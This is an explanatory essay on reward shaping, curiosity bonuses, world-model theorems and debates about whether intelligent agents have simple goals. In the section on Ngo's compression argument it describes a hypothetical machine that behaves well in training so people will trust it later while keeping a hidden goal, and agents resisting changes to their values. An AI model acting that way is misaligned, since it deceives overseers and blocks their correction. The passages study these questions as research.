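The potential of the middle state cancels out. On a longer path, the potentials of all the states between the first and the last cancel in the same way. The term for the final state (γ²Φ₂ here) shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer, or is exactly zero if the path ends at a goal with zero potential. That leaves −Φ₀, which depends only on the starting state. Every path from the same starting state therefore receives the same total from shaping, so the path that was best without shaping is still best with it.

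Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains why shaping can nevertheless speed up learning. Many agents estimate the future reward they can expect from each action in each state, and correct these estimates as they learn. Wiewiora compared an agent that gets shaping rewards with one that gets none but whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s), and proved that both make exactly the same corrections if they have the same experiences. Under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions, they also behave identically. Shaping thus gives an agent a first guess about which states are good. But Wiewiora warns that an agent whose initial estimates are too low may take extremely long to find its goal.

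A reward function with many shaping terms can therefore belong to an agent with one simple goal, and counting the terms would make its values look more complicated than they are. The bird's novelty bonus, by contrast, permanently changes which behaviour earns the most reward. Singh and colleagues note that shaping couldn't have helped the bird that got stuck. The behaviour that trapped it was the best plan according to its faulty model of the world, and shaping doesn't change which plan is best.

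### Is curiosity necessary?

A novelty bonus is an intrinsic reward, meaning a reward for something other than the task itself. The blogger Jacob Cannell and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disagreed online about how much intelligent machines would depend on such rewards. Byrnes suggested that engineers might build a machine with an innate drive to make paperclips. Cannell thought this unlikely, because simple drives such as a reward for points barely work even in Atari games. He argued that intrinsic motivation is both necessary and sufficient in more complex environments.

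Byrnes replied with the example of a developer, Alice, who wants a machine to make her as much money as possible. She could reward it for satisfying its curiosity and also whenever her bank balance goes up. The machine would then have a drive that no human has ever had. Cannell answered that he had meant intrinsic motivation was enough to make a machine powerful, but not safe or useful, and he agreed that developers should combine it with something else. But he expected Alice's machine to end in disaster, and he thought it would be very hard to keep a powerful machine focused on any particular goal instead of on power.

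They also disagreed about what curiosity would lead to. Byrnes worried that a merely curious machine might spend forever studying the colours of pebbles. Cannell preferred a reward for empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect its future. For example, an agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight situations has 3 bits of empowerment (since 2³ = 8), and one that can change nothing has none. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell argues that many human drives that seem separate, including those for knowledge, status and fun, can be derived from empowerment. He accepts that it can't be the only value, since organisms that sought nothing else would never mate.

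Even if Cannell is right that curiosity is necessary, an intelligent agent could still have simple values. "Satisfy curiosity and increase Alice's bank balance" has only two terms and a short description. Byrnes also suggested that curiosity might fade out once a machine was clever enough to work out why exploring is useful, which would leave Alice's machine with one final goal. Sorg and colleagues made a similar conjecture.

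### Montezuma's Revenge and later games

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard example of a game in which rewards for points are not enough to teach an agent. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down ladders, cross a gap by rope and jump over a skull to reach a key. If this took only ten correct choices in a row, with eight options each time, an agent moving at random would succeed about once in a billion attempts (8¹⁰), and it would have no reward to learn from until it did.

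In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues added a novelty bonus to an agent's reward. One neural network with random, fixed connections turned each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learned to predict those numbers. Its predictions became accurate for familiar screens but stayed poor for new ones, so the agent earned a bigger bonus when the second network's error was larger. The agent averaged about 8,200 points, compared with about 2,500 for the same learning method without the bonus and 4,800 for a typical human.

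Cannell's remark about Atari is partly right. MuZero, a much stronger planner than Burda's agent, beat the human benchmark on most of the 57 Atari games using only the score as reward, so simple rewards did more than barely work. But it scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Planning ability doesn't help an agent that has never found a reward to plan for, so stronger agents need fewer rewards only if they are stronger at what the task requires. Humans don't need millions of attempts to find the key, partly because they already know that keys are usually useful.

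Bonuses also help less widely than their success on one game suggests. In 2020, Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues compared several novelty bonuses across many Atari games. The bonuses helped on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but overall they were not meaningfully better than taking a random action now and then. Bonuses can even hurt performance. When Burda and colleagues put a television with unpredictable pictures in a maze, agents rewarded for being surprised took much longer to find the exit.

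Designers can also encourage exploration without changing the reward. Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues built Go-Explore, which records the places it has reached, returns to a promising one and explores from there. It scored far higher than Burda's agent on *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its preference for rarely visited places was part of its search method. An agent can therefore explore systematically without having novelty as a final goal.

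*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) provides a test of whether curiosity is enough. It introduces Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as collecting wood, defeating a zombie and mining a diamond. The score favours breadth. If there were only two achievements, an agent that managed one 80 percent of the time and never managed the other would score 8 percent, while an agent that managed each 20 percent of the time would score 20 percent.

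After a million steps of practice, two agents with only intrinsic rewards scored 2.0 and 2.1 percent, hardly better than the 1.6 percent for random actions. The best agent rewarded for achievements scored 10.0 percent, and human experts scored 50.5 percent. So curiosity alone was far from sufficient with that much practice, though it might do better with more. Hafner did not test Alice's recipe of curiosity plus a reward for the task in these comparisons.

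These scores are also old. In 2025, Antoine Dedieu and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an agent that, after the same million steps, earned slightly more reward in Crafter than the human experts. The improvement came mainly from a better model of the game's world, which the agent could practise in, rather than from a novelty bonus. This fits the idea that a stronger learner can do without such a bonus, although Crafter's own reward, with 22 achievements and a term for health, is not very simple.

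Curiosity still seems to help language models a little, though they might need it less because they begin reinforcement learning with a great deal of knowledge. In 2025, Runpeng Dai and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers to mathematics problems and added a bonus for exploring answers that the models were unlikely to produce or whose value was uncertain. Scores on a difficult mathematics competition were about 3 percentage points higher than with the reward for correct answers alone.

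### Several needs in one number

Some agents need several rewards because they have several needs, not because they are weak. An animal has to keep its temperature, water and energy near certain levels, a process called homeostasis. Hamidi and Deacon note that homeostatic theories of motivation have historically competed with the view that animals maximise reward. In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin combined the two by defining an animal's overall drive as its distance from the ideal levels:

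D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

H is the animal's current condition, hᵢ is its current level of need i, hᵢ* is the ideal level, and n and m are constants. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

If n and m are both 2, D is ordinary straight-line distance. An animal that is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water then has a drive of 5, since 3² + 4² = 5². Eating 3 units of food lowers the drive to 4, so the reward is 1. Drinking 4 units of water instead lowers the drive to 3, so the reward is 2. The same meal would be worth 3 to an animal that was just as hungry but not thirsty, and −3 to one that was neither hungry nor thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin chose constants that also make a given amount of food worth more to a hungrier animal.

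The reward is a difference between two states, much like a shaping reward, so it might seem unable to affect which behaviour is best. But it lacks the factor γ that makes shaping cancel out exactly. If D₀ is the drive at the start and Dₜ is the drive after t steps, the discounted total of all future rewards is:

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping later drives small, with drives in the near future counting more than distant ones. Maximising reward is then equivalent to staying healthy.

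Combining an animal's needs into one number lets a learner built for a single reward look after all of them. The description of the animal's goal is short, but the goal still has as many independent terms as before.

### One learner or several?

A single learner may not be the best choice for balancing several needs. In 2023, Zack Dulberg and colleagues simulated agents that had to keep several bodily levels near their ideal values by visiting different resources in a grid. One design had a single learner with a combined homeostatic reward. The other had a separate learner for each need, which estimated how much each action would help that need. The agent then took the action with the highest total across learners.

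Agents with separate learners kept their levels closer to the ideal. They also coped better when the resources moved, and their advantage grew with the number of needs. This was partly because they explored without any novelty bonus. When an agent had eaten enough, its water learner had more influence and led it to other parts of the grid, where the food learner could also learn. An agent with a single learner depended more on random actions to explore.

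This supports Vamplew and colleagues' argument that tracking objectives separately makes learning more efficient. It doesn't show that having more needs makes an agent more intelligent, because both designs had the same needs, and adding needs made the task harder for both. A stronger single learner might also perform as well as the separate learners. Even an agent with only one final goal, such as making paperclips, could use separate learners for finding wire, repairing its tools and saving power.

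## Does pursuing one goal require a general understanding of the world?

A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips will do better if it can predict what happens when it buys wire, oils a hinge or annoys a supplier. An agent's world model is whatever it uses to make such predictions. If doing well at even one goal required a detailed world model, simple values wouldn't stop an agent from understanding the world. But an agent might get by with habits that are useful only for its one goal.

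*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for many things, including video generators and learned simulators, and that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment. The mathematical results mostly use a narrower definition, in which a world model gives the approximate probability of each possible next state for every current state and action.

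### Agents that accept many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate world model if it can achieve enough different multi-step goals.

Richens and colleagues consider an agent that receives a description of a goal and tries to achieve it. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Harder goals combine simple ones by putting them in order or joining them with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine by completing five steps in order, or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence, which is five in this example.

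For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.25 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time, the agent must succeed at least 60 percent of the time. It must also make the same choice whenever its goal and history are the same, but the proof requires no other assumptions about how it works or how it learned.

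The assumptions about the world are stricter. It must have a finite number of states and probabilities that never change, and the agent must always see the whole state and be able to get from any state to any other. The last assumption rules out permanent mistakes, such as falling off a cliff. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random or can't see the whole state, and to less general agents.

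### Betting on a lever

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a hatch with probability 0.7, and a researcher wants to infer this probability from the agent's behaviour alone. The researcher gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a red button, then pull the lever ten times and see the hatch open at most k times, or it can press a blue button, then pull the lever ten times and see the hatch open more than k times. The agent can affect the hatch only by pulling the lever, so its only real choice is which button to press.

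| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than k |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most k |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

The researcher repeats the offer for every k from 0 to 10. A perfect agent presses the blue button until k reaches 7, then switches to red. Dividing 7 by 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. The estimate is exactly right partly by luck, since the agent would switch at 7 for any probability between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pulls it would switch at 70, which narrows the range to 0.694 to 0.704.

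A less capable agent may switch too early or too late. If δ is 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8. Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate p̂ can never be further from the true probability p than this:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Ten pulls make a goal of depth 21, because each pull involves getting to the lever and then seeing what happens, and the button adds one more. For the lever, the largest possible errors are:

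| Pulls | Depth (n) | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 201 | 0.046 | 0.065 | 0.145 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.046 |

An agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9) thus reveals as much over 1,000 pulls as a perfect agent does over 100. An agent needs a fairly accurate model to pursue long goals at all, but it can remain ignorant of rare events. If the hatch opened once in a thousand pulls, the best bets about 100 pulls would be the same as if it never opened.

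The researcher could reconstruct the whole world model without looking inside the agent by offering it similar bets about every action and outcome. The agent may never have represented the number 0.7. It could even have a giant table that lists the right button for every bet, and the table would contain the same information. Richens and colleagues note that they proved the agent's choices contain a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

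They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents with more training could achieve longer goals, and the models recovered from their choices were more accurate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the formula gave no guarantee of accuracy, but the average error shrank at about the predicted rate. This suggests that the result doesn't require the agent to be reliable at every goal, at least in a very small world.

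The result doesn't hold for agents that optimise only the next step. Suppose a crank can also open the hatch. If such an agent pulls the lever, we learn only that the lever is at least as likely to work as the crank. The agent would make the same choice whether the lever worked 99 percent of the time or 2 percent, as long as the crank was worse. Richens and colleagues proved that no method can use such an agent's choices to put useful limits on these probabilities, even if the agent is perfect at every one-step goal. A bacterium that only adjusts the length of its current run may be close to this kind of agent.

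### Agents with only one goal

A paperclip maker wouldn't accept the researcher's bets. If the researcher asked it to pull a lever ten times for no reason, it would go on making paperclips, whatever k was. An observer can only watch what it would do anyway. If it pulls the lever whenever it needs the wire behind the hatch, this shows that pulling the lever is a good way to get wire, but not that the lever works 70 percent of the time.

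Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much the behaviour of an agent with one reward function reveals. They considered a perfect agent without memory that chooses one of m actions in each of N states. There are m^N possible policies of this kind. The researchers assumed that they knew nothing about the world at first, and proved that each policy is the best one in an equal share of possible worlds. The main reason is symmetry, because swapping the effects of two actions turns a world that suits one policy into a world that suits another. Learning which policy is best therefore provides:

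log₂(m^N) = N log₂ m bits

With two actions and three states, there are eight policies, so knowing which one is best provides 3 bits of information, equivalent to three yes-or-no answers. With 5 actions and 20 states, it provides about 46 bits. A full model of that larger world would need 1,900 separate probabilities (20 × 5 × 19), or about 41 for each bit the best policy provides.

The result is the same for any reward function that depends on the state and isn't constant. A reward for reaching one particular state and a reward that gives all 20 states different values both lead to 46 bits of information about the world. For these agents, a more complicated reward doesn't require more knowledge of the world, so the limit comes from having one fixed goal rather than from the goal being simple.

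Richens and colleagues' theorem is about how many goals an agent can achieve on request, not how many it has of its own, so the agent may have simple values. Its only final goal could be to carry out whatever instruction it receives, as with the XLand agents.

An agent that can't take part in the bets may still have a world model. It may know far more than its choices reveal, just as never losing to beginners doesn't show how strong a chess player is. Researchers can sometimes check by examining the agent's internal activity. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves. The model never saw a board, yet the researchers could work out the state of most squares from its internal activity, which suggests that training on one simple objective had produced at least part of a world model.

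### One goal in changing surroundings

Richens and Everitt (2024) studied agents that have one fixed goal but must make good decisions after many different changes to their environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, they proved that, in almost all environments, such an agent must have learned a causal model of everything that affects its goal. A causal model represents what causes what, so an agent can use it to predict the results of interfering with the world.

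Suppose a program earns a point each time it guesses correctly whether a patient has flu. If it has learned only that flu and fever usually occur together, it may do well in the clinic where it trained. But if a nurse gives every patient a drug that prevents fever, the program should stop treating a normal temperature as a sign of health. If flu becomes more common, the program should also predict more fevers. To handle both changes, it needs a model in which flu causes fever and not the reverse.

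This proof also looks for the point where the best choice switches. Suppose 30 percent of patients in a simulated clinic have flu and a program can't examine anyone. It should guess that each patient is healthy. Researchers then tell it that they will infect a random fraction w of the patients. The share with flu becomes w + 0.3(1 − w), which reaches one half when w is 2/7, or about 29 percent. If the program switches its guess at that point, its behaviour fits only an original rate of 30 percent. Richens and Everitt combine many such changes to recover the whole causal model. If the agent adapts well but not perfectly, they recover an approximate model that may leave out weak causes.

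The model needs to cover only what affects the goal, so the flu program's model doesn't need to include Go. An agent with one goal could have a very narrow or very broad understanding of the world, depending on how much of the world matters to that goal. The proof also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as predictions and diagnoses. Making paperclips does affect the environment, so the result is at most suggestive for a paperclip-making machine.

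Richens and colleagues later noted that coping with new surroundings requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. In an unchanging world, an agent can plan for any goal if it knows what tends to follow each action. It doesn't need to know which of two simultaneous events causes the other, but it may need to if someone interferes with one of them. An agent that practices one goal in many worlds could therefore learn something about causes that it wouldn't learn by practicing many goals in one world.

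### Means and ends

These theorems are about what an agent must know and don't address which goals it can have. Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who wrote the orthogonality entry on Arbital, both argue that an agent able to pursue something as a means could also pursue it as an end, as in the example of aliens paying for paperclips.

Armstrong imagines someone ordering you at gunpoint to do a task you don't care about. You would work hard at every detail, and the threat wouldn't change your intelligence. He then imagines a program with two parts that play these roles. One is an intelligent planner that wants above all to survive, and the other measures progress towards some goal and punishes the planner for failing. The second part can be very simple because it only has to measure. Together they act like an intelligent agent with that goal, and Armstrong thinks a human-like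 planner would soon adopt the goal as its own.

He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent program that only answers questions. A less intelligent machine with any goal could ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, then choose the one that best serves its goal. Anyone who believes that superintelligent agents can't have a particular goal would have to explain why this combination wouldn't work.

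*Orthogonality*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same argument but accepts that any AI training method will make some goals easier to instil than others.

These arguments are strong against the impossibility claim but much weaker against the production claim. The person with a gun to their head learned to read, plan and use tools while pursuing food, company and many other things. The example shows that an intelligent mind can serve one goal, but it doesn't show that a mind could have become intelligent with only that goal.

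A stronger reply to the production claim is that a single final goal creates many instrumental ones, as it did for Silver and colleagues' pebble collector. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* ("terminal" means final) describes a machine whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs matter, so it explores space, and to do that it builds probes. Ten levels below the final goal, it gathers materials for a probe, and at the twentieth level it lays rails for a cart of titanium. At each level it has to avoid disrupting its plans at the levels above. Most of its thinking goes into tasks such as designing probes and factories, and this thinking would hardly change if its final goal were to hoard matter instead.

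Yudkowsky, like Byrnes, suggests that a sufficiently intelligent machine could manage without curiosity. If we can work out that studying electromagnetism would lead to more paperclips, so can such a machine. This assumes that the machine, unlike the short-sighted worm-hunting bird, is already good at working out what will be useful. The goal also has to be demanding, because a machine whose goal was a single paperclip could bend a piece of wire and stop.

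Where both conditions hold, an agent with one final goal may still gain general knowledge. A machine that constantly sets itself new subgoals needs a part that can achieve them, and that part resembles the agent that accepts many goals. If that part can achieve enough different subgoals that take many steps, Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests that it must contain a detailed world model, even though the machine's only final goal is to make paperclips.

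### The cost of flexibility

As Beren Millidge points out in *Orthogonality Is Expensive*, most trained systems lack the separate parts for prediction, planning and goals that would make it easy to swap one goal for another. Engineers accept this because planning from scratch at every step takes a lot of computation. An agent with four possible actions that looks ten steps ahead must compare over a million sequences (4¹⁰) before each move.

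A policy that maps situations directly to actions avoids most of this work, but the agent may learn only facts about the world that help it earn its reward. A hospital delivery robot rewarded for speed would learn which corridors are short but not which ones have patients sleeping nearby, so it wouldn't know which to avoid if the hospital later wanted it to be quiet. Harwood and colleagues' figure of 46 bits gives a rough idea of how much a perfect agent with one reward can leave out.

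Richens and colleagues, by contrast, think their theorem gives engineers more reason to build in a world model explicitly, since a general agent has to learn one anyway. This is compatible with Millidge's argument. A directly learned policy can be general, but it then has to learn all the information that a specialised policy can ignore. Millidge expects different designs to strike different balances between flexibility and the resources they need. He thinks whether the future brings a few general systems or many specialised ones depends on how quickly those resource needs grow as systems become more general.

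Yudkowsky's thesis requires only that at least one suitable design exists for each goal, so he accepts that some designs can pursue only certain goals. In the comments on his entry, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called 99 percent confidence in the thesis far too high. He thought that if the thesis was false, human values were more likely than paperclips to be the goal that efficient agents couldn't have. One possible reason is that developers may be able to train powerful systems reliably only on goals that depend directly on what the systems sense. If so, simple values would be easier to combine with high intelligence than complex ones.

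Real systems fall between the two pictures. AlphaZero's game rules and search procedure would still work if its goal were to lose, but its learned evaluation of positions would not. MuZero learns its own model, but only to predict rewards, good moves and likely results, so less of it would be useful for a new goal. DreamerV3 also learns to reconstruct its observations, so its model should be easier to reuse. *PWM* is closer still to an agent with separate parts, because it first trains a world model on recorded data and then extracts policies from it.

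The Procgen and hide-and-seek agents fit Millidge's description of directly learned policies, and the hide-and-seek agents did have trouble reusing their skills. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes a mixed case, MR.Q, an agent that uses some methods for learning world models but never plans with one. Like DreamerV3, MR.Q worked on several kinds of task with the same settings.

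Language models have no separate planner that an engineer could detach, but they accept a huge variety of instructions. The theorem gives some reason to expect that they have detailed world models, but only of the parts of the world where they can reliably achieve goals that take many steps. A researcher could offer a language model the bets about the lever in plain English, which would be impossible with AlphaZero.

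## Do goals become simpler or more complicated as intelligence grows?

As an agent's understanding of the world improves, its goals may change. If goals tend to become simpler, the most intelligent agents might have very simple values, even though a human's values seem more complicated than a bacterium's. If goals tend to become more complicated, simple values would be a sign that an agent has a lot left to learn. There are serious arguments for both views but little direct evidence for either. Most of the relevant measurements are of how consistently agents pursue their goals, not how complicated those goals are.

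### Compressing beliefs and goals

In 2024, the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out an argument that very intelligent machines would end up with extremely simple goals. He was trying to restate some of Yudkowsky's ideas in his own terms, and he did not fully endorse the argument.

Ngo's argument starts from the idea that intelligence involves compression, which means finding patterns that let the same information be described more briefly. In training, a language model's penalty for each word, measured in bits, is roughly the space it needs to store that word, so a better predictor can store the same text in less space. Ngo then supposes that the pressures that compress an agent's beliefs will also compress its goals.

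He thinks the simplest goals probably have two properties. First, the agent can value each part of the world separately and add up the results. A paperclip maker can do this by counting paperclips, but the success of a dinner party depends on how the guests, food and conversation go together. Second, the goals have a broad scope. A goal limited to "this room" is more complicated because it needs a definition of the room that covers doorways and cupboards. A machine whose goal had both properties might try to fill the universe with copies of some tiny pattern that means nothing to people, which Yudkowsky calls a squiggle.

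Developers would presumably penalise a machine that made squiggles during training. But a machine that knew it was in training might behave well so that people would trust it later. Almost any long-term goal would give it a reason to do this, so people could infer little about its goal from its behaviour. A pressure towards simplicity could then simplify the goal without changing the behaviour.

Ngo compares this process to becoming a utilitarian. Someone may start out valuing honesty, dignity and kindness separately, then come to see them all as rough guides to increasing welfare. Some utilitarians go further and reduce welfare to pleasure, and the most extreme would fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces pleasure most efficiently.

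Ngo also raised several objections to his own claim. Highly compressed knowledge can be slow to use, since a chemist who had to derive every boiling point from physics would get little done. A park ranger who learns about evolution doesn't forget what each animal eats, and the theory organises those facts without replacing them. Ngo therefore weakened his claim, suggesting that intelligence makes an agent's ideas more systematic, so that it could derive most of them from a few basic ones even if it stores as many as before. An agent whose goals were systematic in this way could have a long list of rules for daily life but only one or two final goals.

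Goals might also be under less pressure than beliefs. False beliefs lead to bad predictions, but no observation can show that valuing both honesty and jazz is a mistake. Ngo replies that beliefs and goals are hard to separate, and that an agent with many conflicting goals will struggle to act, especially in unfamiliar situations. This seems to be a better argument for settling conflicts between goals than for having fewer of them, since an agent could keep all its values and decide how much each one matters.

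The objection Ngo found most compelling is that agents would resist the change. An agent that values dignity for its own sake has a good reason not to become one that values only squiggles, and it might even give up some intelligence to avoid this.

In the discussion of Ngo's argument, one commenter who defended the squiggle scenario guessed that about one in four uncontrolled superintelligent machines would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles, though this guess could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The commenter also would not be shocked if such machines had goals far more complicated than human ones.

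### Shorter descriptions of the same goal

Another commenter, sunwillrise, objected that Ngo had confused a shorter description of a goal with a simpler goal. Suppose a machine has to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers 1 to 10, then becomes more intelligent and realises that these are the even numbers. Its description of the goal is now shorter, but the same numbers still satisfy the goal.

As a rough illustration, specifying an arbitrary selection from ten numbers takes 10 bits, one for each number. If the machine has 32 concepts and "even" is one of them, it can specify the even numbers in 5 bits, because it only has to pick one concept from its vocabulary.

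Ngo replied that old goals don't always translate so neatly. People who thought the Earth was flat might have wanted to reach its edge. Once they learned that it has no edge, they would have to imagine a world with different physics to describe that goal exactly. Ngo thought they would be more likely to replace it with something simple, such as going into space or reaching the poles. Sunwillrise still expected most goals to survive translation with only slight changes, and added that better concepts let an agent draw finer distinctions, which makes new complicated goals possible as well as simple ones.

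Suppose someone later offers the machine the number 12, which is not on its list. A machine that wants one of the five listed numbers will refuse, but a machine that wants an even number will accept. The two descriptions of the goal agree in every familiar case but imply different choices about 12. Compression therefore changes the goal only if the machine starts to treat the rule as what it wants, instead of as a summary of the list.

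Greater knowledge can also make a goal look more complicated than it is. One blogger argued that very intelligent agents can't have very simple goals, using the example of a program that hunts for yellow cheese in a video game. A superintelligent version in a maze with no yellow cheese might plan to persuade the programmers to put some back, so its idea of success would involve programmers and computers as well as cheese. A commenter answered that we can describe both programs from our own point of view, and that by this standard a smarter program can have a richer idea of its goal without having a different goal.

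Even if intelligence shortens the description of each goal, the total length may still grow because more intelligent agents have more concepts. A mouse, for example, has no concept of calculus. If it had 100 concepts that took 50 bits each, describing them would take 5,000 bits, while a mathematician's 10,000 concepts would take 200,000 bits at only 20 bits each. The commenter who ranked a paramecium, a dog and a human by the complexity of their goals made the same point.

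### Can intelligence change while values stay fixed?

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor doubts that an agent's mind divides neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which don't. In her 2024 obliqueness thesis, she rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the idea that all agents converge on the same final goals as they become more intelligent. She expects greater intelligence to change an agent's values without fully determining them.

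Taylor argues that agents state their values in terms of their concepts, and that intelligent agents revise their concepts. Humans evolved to care about things such as food and social acceptance long before anyone knew any physics. People who learn physics sometimes wonder whether free will and morality are real, and are then unsure how to apply their old values. Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating values from old concepts into new ones. She suggests that paperclips make most sense as a goal for an agent of roughly human intelligence. A much less intelligent agent would have no concept of a paperclip, and a much more intelligent one might find the category unnatural.

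She also argues that behaviour alone can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20 percent chance of rain and rates getting soaked at −10, while Bob thinks the chance is 50 percent but rates getting soaked at −4. Both expect to lose 2 units by leaving their umbrellas at home, so each will carry one if the nuisance of doing so is less than 2 units. An observer who saw only this choice couldn't tell whether they differed in their beliefs or their values. Watching them make other choices would help, but Taylor points out that we can change the probabilities of any agent that maximises expected value, and adjust its values to compensate, without changing any of its choices.

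These arguments are better at showing that values will change than at showing how. In some of Taylor's examples, values become simpler. For instance, people who have thought hard about personal identity may stop caring whether their bodies are made of the same atoms, which removes a distinction from their values. But learning more could just as easily add distinctions. Taylor guesses that the angle between intelligence and values is about 3 degrees, where 90 would mean they were independent, but she admits that it is unclear what this number measures.

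### Goals that promote intelligence

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further than Taylor. It predicts that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open will usually beat those with goals such as making paperclips.

On this view, a fixed goal has disadvantages. A paperclip maker has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes. It also has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less devoted to paperclips. The usual reply is that the machine can seek intelligence as a means of making paperclips. According to the essay, this is possible, but the goal would probably not survive repeated self-modification and competition.

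How much this disadvantage matters depends on its size and on how long the competition lasts. Suppose one machine's resources grow by 10 percent a year and a paperclip maker's grow by 9.9 percent because of the extra work. If they start out equal, the first machine will be only about 10 percent ahead after a century, but it will have about two and a half times as much after a thousand years. If the paperclip maker gained control of everything early on, the competition would end before its disadvantage mattered. The essay treats this as the strongest objection and replies that even a machine with no rivals would need great intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for unknown threats. That may be so, but a machine could need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake.

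Ants are a possible counterexample. A commenter pointed out that they are enormously successful because they suit their surroundings, although DNA lets them evolve only slowly. Software could replicate using few resources and copy useful mechanisms from its competitors, so huge numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might defeat a few very intelligent ones. The essayist replied that ants aren't competing with us to control the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This reply makes controlling ants sound easier than it is. The United States began a campaign to eradicate imported fire ants in 1957, and they are now more widespread than they were then. Selection favours whatever survives and reproduces, which may or may not require intelligence.

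If the essay is nevertheless right, competition would produce extremely intelligent agents with simple values, though not the ones that paperclip stories suggest. An agent that cared only about becoming more intelligent would have simple values, because that goal has one term and a short description. The essay also predicts that capable systems will develop motivations that are more abstract and depend more on context, and these might be complicated. It lists findings that would count against its view, such as more capable models keeping their original training targets despite major changes in their concepts, or agents with narrow goals regularly beating agents that optimise for intelligence.

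### Consistent goals need not be simple

Taylor also expects intelligent agents to become more coherent. Coherence is how well we can explain an agent's behaviour as the pursuit of one consistent set of goals. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay 10 cents for each swap. After three swaps, this person has the original drink back and is 30 cents poorer. An intelligent agent has a reason to avoid such losses, and can do so by ranking the drinks consistently, however many there are and however strange the ranking.

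Coherence and simplicity can therefore occur in any combination.

| | Simple goals | Complicated goals |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | A thermostat that keeps a room at 20 degrees | A doctor who weighs thirty considerations in the same way for every patient |
| Inconsistent | A faulty thermostat that runs the heating and the cooling at once | A doctor whose priorities change from one patient to the next |

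An agent could become more coherent by dropping all but one of its goals, as Ngo's argument suggests, or by working out fixed trade-offs between them. We couldn't determine which had happened just from evidence that intelligent agents are coherent. And if they turned out to be incoherent, we couldn't conclude that their goals were complicated.

### Ranking 60 creatures, organisations and machines

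Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, suspected that coherence falls as intelligence rises. Humans are apparently the most intelligent animals, yet we change our minds, break our resolutions and work against our own interests. In 2023 he published a small survey to test this idea, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence.

Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people who all had or were studying for a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in total. Five people then ranked these by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both wrote a list and ranked intelligence.) He shuffled the lists and didn't tell anyone his hypothesis. Nobody ranked both qualities, so no one could make the two rankings fit a theory about how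 intelligence and coherence were related.

The first group answered the question "How intelligent is this entity?" The instructions said that this meant capability, not how effectively the entity used it. Sohl-Dickstein phrased the question about coherence in three ways:

- how well trying to "optimize a single fixed utility function" explains the entity's behaviour (a utility function gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes)
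- how well its behaviour fits goals that don't conflict with each other
- how far it is from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior"

He averaged the rankings within each group. The more intelligent living creatures tended to rank lower for coherence, as did the more intelligent organisations and machine learning models. People judged machine learning models to be far less coherent than living things of similar estimated intelligence.

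The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein thought the negative relationship was too strong to be explained by this disagreement, but he warned that the raters may have understood the question differently. He called the survey a pilot because it relied on the subjective judgements of a few people who had similar backgrounds and all knew him.

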